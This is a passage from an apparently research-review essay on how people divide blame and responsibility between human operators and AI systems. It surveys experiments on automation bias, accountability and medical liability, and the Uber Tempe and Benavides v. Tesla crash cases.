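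In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, argues from the second result that the public may react too weakly to faulty AI in cars. He expects the public, and perhaps the courts, to let manufacturers off lightly, and thinks regulators may have to set safety standards to correct for this.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such leniency in three studies with 628 people. The cases came from driving, medicine and the military, and the human and the machine acted independently. People blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines.

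In their third study, however, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. The operator's blame may therefore not stay at 80 when the AI's falls to 60, as it does in the invented figures above. If observers are dividing a partly fixed amount of blame, those who excuse the AI will blame the operator more, and the increase in her share will reflect a real increase in blame. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the loan experiments with separate ratings for each party.

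An audit of decisions made by a loan officer and an AI should establish what each did before anyone announces that "the team" was at fault. If the records show that the AI proposed the discriminatory limits and that the officer objected, observers can judge each by their own conduct. The EU AI Act will require deployers to keep system logs, which could help if they also record what the operator saw and did.

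### When the AI only gives a warning

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports a preregistered study in which 746 people were given stories about a driver with an AI assistant. The assistant helped by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, or was inactive, and the driver always made the final decision. Participants rated separately how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

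| Change when the assistant was active | After a crash | When no crash occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's responsibility | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
| Assistant's responsibility | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |

The AI lowered the human's responsibility here, unlike in the loan experiments, but both results could hold for the same operator because the researchers made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI's help with one who did not, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. For example, observers might rate an operator's blame at 90 if she worked alone, 75 with an AI and 60 with a colleague. The AI would then reduce her blame, but by less than a colleague would.

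The assistant received far more credit than blame. After a crash, participants rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active assistant, but when there was no crash they rated the two about equally responsible. In *Who's to Blame?*, a Neuroscience News article on the study, Bahrami attributes this to people applying looser standards when no harm has occurred, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame it.

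The driver lost more credit for a safe outcome (43 points) than blame for a crash (28 points). The uncertainty around the two figures overlaps slightly, so the true difference may be smaller. It would still matter to a plant operator, because most of her nights end safely. If observers credit the AI for those nights and hold her responsible for the exceptions, they will underrate her work.

Participants insisted that the assistant was only a tool. To test whether people would treat any tool this way, Longin and colleagues gave 194 people the crash stories with an ordinary warning device that had no AI. These participants did not rate the device as more responsible when it was active, so people seem to hold an AI responsible in a way that they do not hold other equipment. It is less clear that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the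 ordinary device was active. The researchers did not count that difference as significant, but it is not far from the 28-point difference with the AI.

### Comparing the set-ups

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the situations that participants judged, and some from the answers they could give:

| Study | Who acted and who could override | Parties that participants could blame | Measure |
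|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | The team decided jointly; the story did not specify who could overrule whom | The human and the teammate | One shared slider |
| Awad and colleagues | Two drivers shared control of one car | The two drivers | Allocation of blame |
| Meier and colleagues | The human and the machine each acted independently | The human and the machine | Judgements of blame and causal responsibility |
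| Longin and colleagues | The driver acted, with or without the AI's help | The driver and the assistant | Separate ratings |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | The participant could reject the expert's advice or veto its decision | The participant and the expert, plus the AI's programmer and seller | Separate ratings |

Observers judge the human most harshly when the human and the AI share control and either both made mistakes or nobody knows which did. Many real accidents fit this description until investigators report, which is consistent with Elish's view that operators are most exposed to blame in the early days after an accident.

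The right to override had no clear effect on how participants rated themselves or the experts in the one experiment that varied it. Tolmeijer and colleagues gave half of their participants an expert's advice before they chose. For the other half, the expert's choice took effect unless they vetoed it. The researchers note that the contrast was slight, since participants in both groups had to act to depart from the expert's suggestion. The result therefore does not establish that observers would judge an operator who approves every shutdown the same as one who only watches.

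None of these results shows that operators get more blame than they deserve, which is what the idea of a moral crumple zone requires. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split of blame as the right answer because their story favoured neither party. But readers know that banks usually give staff authority over software. They could reasonably assume that the employee had more power to prevent the mistake and give her 65 of the 100 points. To show that the blame is excessive, researchers would have to specify how much power she had, vary it, and check whether she was blamed less when she had less power.

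The loan experiments did not do this. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or the human had to follow strict procedures. The night operator, who had ten minutes and only the AI's evidence, is close to that case. Observers who understood her position might excuse her, but the first reports of an accident seldom explain the operator's position. How operators judge their own share of responsibility after a real task is a separate question.

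### How trust in the AI affects blame

After a failure, an observer who trusts the AI might assume that such a good system can't have been the cause, and so blame the operator. Or the observer might think the operator was right to rely on the AI, and so blame the AI for not performing as expected.

*Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) found evidence for the second response. The study asked 48 people about a human analyst who worked with an AI, before and after an error. Those who believed more strongly that automation performs perfectly blamed the analyst less and the AI more. People who considered themselves experts on AI also blamed it more, but only after the error. The sample is too small to tell how strong these links are. With 48 people, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to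 above 0.5.

If the finding holds, observers may put more of the blame for a failure on a vendor that advertised its system as infallible, and may feel some sympathy for the operator who believed the advertisement. Trusting an AI more than a person does not necessarily mean holding it more responsible, because an observer can expect an AI to do its job well and still think it is the wrong kind of thing to blame. Participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (5.7 against 5.2 out of 7) but less morally trustworthy (4.5 against 5.0). Many thought that words such as "sincere" did not apply to the AI at all.

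### Credit for catching a mistake

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, a human expert's errors lowered people's trust in the expert but did not significantly change their trust in the AI that checked the expert's work. The 157 participants played students choosing courses with an academic adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first missed that one course was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, an AI found it when the adviser asked for a check, or an AI monitoring the session flagged it. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

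Participants who saw the mistake were also less willing to use that adviser again, and the AI gained no clear credit for correcting it. Longin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, gave an AI generous credit when no crash occurred. The difference may arise because trust is an expectation about the future, and an AI that corrects one mistake may only have done what people already expected.

The researchers interpret the result as a sign that responsibility stays with the human expert. That goes beyond the data, because they measured trust and did not ask who was responsible. The loss of trust is also fair, since the adviser made the mistake and the AI did not.

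Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) applied the design to medicine. They asked 166 people to imagine themselves as patients and watch a simulated ultrasound scan of a leg for blood clots. The technician made either two mistakes or none, but always obtained a satisfactory scan in the end. When the researchers combined these results with the earlier ones, they found that mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human, including expertise, integrity and goodwill, but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the human and AI as a team. The researchers note that they did not directly test whether the human lost more trust than the AI.

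This suggests that a safety net may protect the people who depend on an operator's work without protecting her reputation. But in both experiments, the AI corrected a person and was always right. The night operator's job is to correct the AI, and neither experiment tested whether observers would credit her for doing so.

The way the AI entered the work also changed how skilled the technician seemed. Participants rated expertise from 1 to 7, and the averages below combine experts who made mistakes with those who did not:

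| Method of checking | Academic adviser | Ultrasound technician |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| The expert asked an AI to check | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| An AI checked automatically | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The academic adviser's ratings hardly varied, but the technician seemed clearly more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically. Observers may therefore have given the technician some of the credit for the AI's checks. But the rating in the first row may be low simply because, without an AI, the technician stopped twice to consult a reference book in front of the patient, even when nothing was wrong with the scan.

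## How operators judge their own share

Most of the participants who assigned blame in those experiments had only read a story or watched a video. An operator who has just worked with an AI knows how hard the task was, how often she overruled the AI and sometimes how often she was right to do so. If that experience gives her an accurate idea of her contribution, her account is a useful check on observers' assumptions.

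### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested this with the inspection task described earlier, in which students accepted or rejected rectangles with the help of a red or green light. They compared participants' *felt* responsibility with the ResQu scores of an ideal participant (*predicted* responsibility) and of the real participants (*measured* responsibility). Felt responsibility was the average of three ratings from 1 to 7, including how far participants agreed that they could have done as well without the system.

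After the first experiment with 60 students, Douer and Meyer ran a second with 30 more, all weak inspectors helped by strong systems. One system had the same threshold as before. The other had such a cautious threshold that it gave a red light for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of good ones.

| Participant's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
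| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.3, cautious (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |

The measured scores correlated strongly with the predictions (0.98), and the felt ratings correlated strongly with the measured scores (0.94). Both correlations compare six group averages, so they do not show how well any one person judged her own contribution. Despite the high correlation, the measured scores covered a narrower range (43% to 85%) than the predictions (12% to 87%), so participants adjusted to the system in the right direction but not far enough.

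How responsible participants felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. An operator might therefore feel she adds little just because her AI seems impressive. However, participants rated the system and their own contribution on the same questionnaire, which can make the two ratings look more closely linked than they are.

### Why weak inspectors took on too much

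Behaviour differed most from the prediction when weak inspectors worked with a strong system. These inspectors gave the system's light too little weight, even though an inspector of that ability would classify only about 69% of items correctly alone, against 87% for the system.

Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability. Yet the participants knew the system was better, rating its ability at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1 in the second experiment. They seem to have missed how seldom the weaker judge should overrule the stronger one. Their own opinion should have counted for very little here, though someone who is right 69% of the time naturally feels that it should count for something.

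With the cautious system, participants made a different mistake by giving its green lights too little weight. The green lights were right 99% of the time, so participants should have accepted almost every item that got one, but they still rejected the longer rectangles. They sensibly gave the red lights little weight, since only about half of those marked a defective item. The chemical plant's alarm system also gives many false alarms but is reliable when it stays silent, and an operator who is tired of the false alarms may not notice that reliability.

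### An operator and his managers disagree

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and indicates that a full container is empty. If the operator then starts the wash, detergent ruins the milk.

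Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Climbing up to look inside a container costs the factory an average of 750 shekels in lost production, and washing a full one costs 5,040. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, he is right only about once in 445 times, so obeying the alert costs about 11 shekels on average and checking costs nearly 750. An ideal operator would always obey, which gives him a ResQu score of zero.

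The researchers described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. They asked five employees how responsible he was for the loss. Among the five, the control-room operator thought the man's responsibility was low, because the alerts are reliable and operators normally obey them. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all thought it was high or complete.

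The evidence comes from only one person per job, and the operator had an obvious interest in his answer. The supervisor reasonably objected that he had filled that container half an hour earlier and the operator could have called him. The calculation leaves out that option. If an operator already had doubts, a call that settled the matter would have been worth making if it cost less than about 11 shekels (about three dollars). A score of zero therefore depends on which choices the researchers included.

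Douer and Meyer's laboratory data do not settle whether people generally judge others more harshly than themselves, because participants reported how much they had used the system's advice in their own case, but judged who was formally responsible in the other person's. Weak inspectors with the strong system rated their own responsibility at 2.5, but agreed at 4.3 that a human using it "remains responsible" for the process. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of ratings and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The dairy paper describes the same line of research as showing that people hold others more responsible.

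### Learning from one score at the end

The inspectors found out after every rectangle whether they were right, but operators often have to wait for a result that depends on many earlier decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game and analysed six games played by each of 26 people.

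Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. Up to seven times a game, at one-minute intervals, one AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defense and another recommended how many to use for attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide each time. A final score appeared when the game ended.

The defence adviser recommended sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players did better if they sent defenders later and a few at a time. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, and the timing of the attack made less difference to the score. But after a bad game, players often kept their defensive plan and delayed their attack. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame. A player cannot tell from a single score which of seven allocations went wrong, or which adviser to doubt. Players may have assumed that they lost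 because they had too few aircraft in reserve, and so rejected the attack adviser's timing when the defence adviser's was the bigger problem.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from the players' moves. After each game, they also asked players whether either adviser had given a completely wrong suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers. They identified the best defence from the scores in these games and did not prove that it was best. The study had no comparison group that received immediate feedback. Feedback was also only partly delayed, because the screen showed both sides' running scores throughout.

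The statistics are also doubtful, because the published coefficients and standard errors imply that the main comparison of attack timing rests on only 27 pairs of consecutive games. They also suggest that the model counted every pair that began with a given timing, even if the player kept that timing in the second game. If so, the significant result is that players had attacked early in 11 of 13 bad games and in only 4 of 14 good ones. That would not show that players switched more often after losing, and attacking later would look like a sensible correction. The game is best used to suggest a hypothesis for a larger experiment.

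### Blaming a teammate and claiming the credit

Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, had 31 people play an air-traffic game with six AI teammates in turn. The players guided aircraft past a danger zone and could blame the AI directly. Three of the teammates had human faces and a voice, and three looked like machines. Each teammate wore one, two or three stars to show its rank, and the player held a two-star rank.

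The researchers counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or switching to manual control as no trust. This measures reliance rather than trust, because a player who had no time to respond would count as distrustful. Players accepted 1,688 recommendations and did not accept 6,507. After each mission, they rated from 1 to 7 how responsible they held their partner for the team's errors and problems.

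On average, participants blamed the three-star human-like teammate 0.62 points more than the one-star version, and 0.92 points more on hard missions. They were also more likely to accept the one-star version's recommendations than the three-star version's, although all six teammates made errors at the same rate.

Gall and Stanton conclude that people with a human-like subordinate accept more of the blame themselves, but their scale cannot show this because it measured only how much players blamed the partner. A player who blamed the AI less might have blamed bad luck, or nobody. Rank also may not have caused the difference, because players did not rate the three-star teammates as more like leaders than the one-star ones, and each human-like rank had a different face. An earlier study by Hinds and colleagues, which Gall and Stanton cite, provides better evidence about self-blame. People in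 that study felt less responsible when their robot partner was a supervisor than when it was a peer or a subordinate.

*When Humans Collaborate with AI* (Gill, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on medical triage, tax filing and student grading, which found no evidence that people used the AI as a scapegoat. When things went well, however, participants took more credit than they gave the AI. These results differ slightly from those of the loan experiments, in which participants played down their own responsibility for a mistake.

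Gill and colleagues also found that people who overruled the AI received more blame for a bad outcome, and more credit for a good one, than people who followed it. An operator who suspects a false alarm therefore risks more of her reputation by overriding the alarm than by following it.

### Feeling less in control

An operator who feels that she contributes little may stop trying. Psychologists have studied part of this as the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing something through one's own action. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people without flying expertise supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the route, avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, dialling it in and pressing a button to engage it. The participant did all three, the last two, only the last, or none.

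Participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. They also estimated the time between the button press and a message reporting the result. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so researchers use the estimate as an indirect measure of agency.

With each step that the automation took over, the ratings fell and the estimated intervals grew longer. Full automation is harder to compare with the other conditions because there was no button press, and participants timed the interval from a light and a sound instead. But the intervals also lengthened across the three conditions in which participants pressed the same button. Participants evidently felt less like they were acting when they approved somebody else's plan than when they carried out their own.

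The participants were right, since they were doing less. Berberian and colleagues left open whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance.

More automation need not weaken an operator's sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites evidence that automated help can strengthen it if people keep directing the task and their results improve, but predicts that beyond some point further automation weakens it. A review, *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describes experiments in which people felt less agency when they acted on orders or had only one option. By that reasoning, an AI that sets out evidence for several actions should leave the night operator feeling more involved than one that recommends a shutdown and waits for her to agree.

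### Checking after a robot

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it with others than when doing it alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether it also occurs when people share a task with a machine. They had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. The rest believed that a robot arm had already inspected their boards, and saw red marks where it had found defects.

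The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images and missed five in the last 80. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students who worked alone found 4.2. Yet the two groups seemed to search equally hard. The images were blurred except in a small window that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and did not rush. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the boards less attentively. A plant could not detect this by logging which screens its operators opened.

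Loafing is only one possible reason. Throughout the first 240 images, students who worked alone had found defects themselves, while those who followed the robot had seen only defects it had already marked. The students with the robot had less practice at finding defects and good reason to expect no unmarked ones. The experiment also had no human partner for comparison.

When one person inspects after another, the second person's effort seems to depend on how good the first is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found no loafing when the first inspector was moderately reliable, and that people may even work harder when the first inspector is poor.

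What a company calls its AI might also affect how closely managers check its work. The magazine Success reported an experiment in which managers reviewed documents supposedly made by an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague or a named AI "team member". At companies that already treat AI as an employee, managers monitored the AI team member's work 16% less than the tool's. Differences across all 813 responses were small, so this subgroup result needs to be replicated.

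### From reliance to effort and back

Together these experiments suggest how an operator's reliance could feed on itself. The night operator follows the AI because it is usually right, feels that she adds little, and looks at the gauges less carefully. When she misses a fault, she learns of it weeks later, blames the wrong thing and changes a habit that had nothing to do with it. The evidence is much better for some of these links than for others:

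| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI does more or does it better, so the operator feels she contributes less | Tested by Berberian and colleagues and by Douer and Meyer |
| She feels she contributes less, so she tries less | Inferred; none of these experiments varied the feeling by itself |
| A reliable machine has already checked, so she misses more of its errors | Tested by Cymek and colleagues, but the reason is unclear |
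| She learns the result late, so she faults the wrong cause | Suggested by the naval game, which had no group with immediate feedback |
| The wrong lesson makes her rely on the AI even more | Untested |

Douer and Meyer's results count somewhat against the second link. Weak inspectors with a strong system felt less responsible than any other group, yet still interfered too much. But they earned points for each correct answer and worked for only 200 trials, so they had little reason or time to give up. The last link could also run the other way, because an operator who wrongly blames the AI for a failure may rely on it less.

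Douer and Meyer suggest showing operators their actual contribution scores to correct false impressions. If feeling unimportant does reduce effort, the scores could do harm, since an operator who learned that hers was 12% might check even less. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same AI and the same planted faults, and showing only one group its scores.

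## Whether holding operators accountable makes them more careful

Plant managers who fear that operators have stopped checking an AI's output could tell them that they will have to answer for whatever they miss. The operators might then check more carefully, or they might do whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which may be to agree with the AI. An operator who dismisses the AI's alarm before a rupture has to explain why she overruled it, while one who shuts down a healthy reactor can say she followed the AI. Gill and colleagues found that people who overrule an AI get more blame for a bad outcome, which suggests that operators have reason to worry about doing so.

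### Accountability in the flight simulator

The best evidence that accountability helps is an old study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid and varied what they were accountable for. Participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce these errors. A manager who holds an operator accountable for output should not expect this to make her check alarms better.

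The same group's earlier experiment with 80 students suggests why accountability might work. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the students underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Yet nearly a quarter of them followed all six of its false instructions. They already doubted the aid and had accurate gauges in front of them, so a stronger reason to check the gauges could have made a difference.

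In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. The instruction may have added little because pilots, unlike the students, already answer for their flights every working day. In a later analysis of the data, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, however, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

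Evidence from current AI is more limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. In the emissions-checking experiment by Beck and colleagues, offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but offering a bonus is different from requiring people to justify their decisions.

### What jurors make of a physician who overrules the AI

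Accountability outside the laboratory often means legal liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so higher ratings imply a lower risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and analyzed the remaining 1,356.

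In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| Average rating | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
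|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised the standard dose; physician accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advised the standard dose; physician rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| AI advised the unusual dose; physician accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advised the unusual dose; physician rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published figure for German physicians in the third row is 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

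In all four groups, a physician who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating. When the advice was unusual, whether the physician accepted or rejected it made little or no difference to the rating.

In the 2020 averages, the AI's agreement raised the physician's rating by 1.2 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.7, whether or not the AI agreed. American participants therefore gave the AI's opinion more weight than medical custom. In the 2023 sample, the AI's agreement raised the rating by only 0.4 points, and the standard dose raised it by 0.3. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the later study also worded its question differently, so the drop is hard to interpret.

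In an invented example, a physician thinks the standard dose has a 30% chance of harming her patient and an unusual dose has a 20% chance. The AI recommends the standard dose. If the patient is harmed, a jury would find against the physician 20% of the time if she had accepted the advice and 40% of the time if she had rejected it. Her risk of losing a lawsuit is then 6% with the standard dose (0.3 × 0.2) and 8% with the unusual one (0.2 × 0.4). To protect herself, she would choose the standard dose, even though she thinks it is more likely to harm the patient. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough difference in the chance of harm could and should outweigh the legal incentive.

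Jurors also see a biased sample of the cases in which physicians reject an AI's advice, because a patient whose physician was right to reject it has no reason to sue. These stories have the same bias, since every physician who rejected the AI's advice made a harmful choice.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and 72.9% did when the AI had found it, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. To avoid being blamed for missing something the AI found, a radiologist could agree with every flag it raises, and some of her patients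 would then undergo needless follow-up.

Among participants who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, those who were told how often its "no bleed" results are wrong were less likely to side with the patient, and only a third did so. Presumably they took the figure as a reminder that even a good reader misses some bleeds.

The radiologist's procedure also affected participants' judgments. In a follow-up experiment, 282 people considered the case of a 50-year-old patient whose brain scan an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* says that the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient received a blood-thinning drug. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State reports that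 nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist breached the duty of care with the single reading, compared with 53% for the double reading.

So participants gave credit for a careful process even though the mistake was the same. The experiment doesn't show how much of that credit was for looking twice and how much was for making the first look independently. It also doesn't show that reading twice catches more bleeds, though reading twice resembles the cognitive forcing that reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower liability.

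All of these experiments measured jurors' opinions, not whether physicians respond to them. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study on psychiatry, physicians were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differs from the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that a clinician may be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. It also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

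### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

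The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation just to soften the impact, and to leave the response to the operator. But the software could not alert the operator to a possible collision, according to the investigators' preliminary findings reported by KJZZ (2018).

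Uber had also made the operator's job harder. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had removed the second operator from the car. It could use recordings to check how its operators behaved, but rarely did.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight of operators and protection against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. By law the NTSB doesn't assign blame, so the order of its findings doesn't rank the parties by guilt.

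Only the operator faced criminal charges. A prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. That November, the county attorney had still not decided whether to charge the operator, according to Insurance Journal (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The threat of prosecution did not keep the Uber operator's eyes on the road before the Tempe crash. Physical risk to operators themselves may not be enough to keep them attentive either. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. After the Tempe crash, but before the grand jury indicted anyone, Uber put a second operator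 back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems switched on.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In the second case a jury could divide the fault. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, a system that helps steer the car and control its speed but requires the driver to supervise. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

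Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School, the judge largely rejected that argument before the trial and let the main claims go to a jury, which in August 2025 found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs said the car lacked three safeguards: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that these safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause other crashes. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance.

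The point about the accelerator is stronger because it concerns what would have prevented this crash. Industry custom may matter to a court, but it does not show that Tesla could not have added the safeguards. Even so, a driver without Autopilot might also have reached for his phone, so the plaintiffs' case depends partly on their claim that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In September the plaintiffs urged that court to keep the verdict (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026), and in November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash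 Verdict*, 2026).

### Legal fault and the power to prevent a crash

| Party | What it could have done | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's operator | Watched the road | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; probation |
| Uber | Kept the second operator and Volvo's safety systems; checked how operators behaved | No criminal charge |
| McGee | Watched the road; taken his foot off the accelerator | 67% of the fault |
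| Tesla | Restricted where Autopilot works; monitored the driver by camera | 33% of the fault; $243 million, under appeal |

The two cases are hard to compare directly, because a criminal court decides whether a defendant is guilty, while this civil jury had to divide 100% of the fault between two parties. But more than one party can be able to prevent the same harm. McGee could have prevented the crash on his own, and if the plaintiffs are right about the missing safeguards, so could Tesla. Both would then score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, described earlier.

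The operator and McGee had the last chance to act, but each could protect only the people in front of one car, while the companies could act months in advance and for every car they had on the road. Elish's moral crumple zone fits the Tempe case only in part, since the operator could have looked up. But if courts want to prevent future crashes, penalizing the company addresses more of the causes.

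### Accountable for what, and with what means

Psychologists who study accountability expect it to help only under certain conditions. In their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, as operators might if their managers praise the AI every week.

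This favours holding operators accountable for their process rather than for the outcome. An operator who is accountable only for ruptures and lost production has few outcomes to learn from and good reason to choose the option that is easiest to defend. If she is accountable for her process, her supervisor might ask which independent reading she checked before she accepted or dismissed an alarm, even on nights when nothing went wrong. The opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly recommends that clinicians record a reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice, other than the fact that the AI gave it. The obvious risk is that people will fill in the record as a formality.

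Neither kind of accountability helps much if the operator lacks the time or evidence to check. In signal detection terms, accountability can always shift her threshold for acting, but it can raise her sensitivity only if she has more evidence to examine. The students in the simulator had accurate gauges, and Uber's operator had a lit road and several seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute and a misleading symbol. The threat of a stricter inquiry would not have helped them identify the aircraft. It might have made them hold their fire, but that would have been the wrong choice against a real missile.

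More checking can also be a waste. In the cheese factory described earlier, an operator who feared a reprimand might look inside every container, at an average cost of 750 shekels, to avoid an expected loss of 11 shekels.

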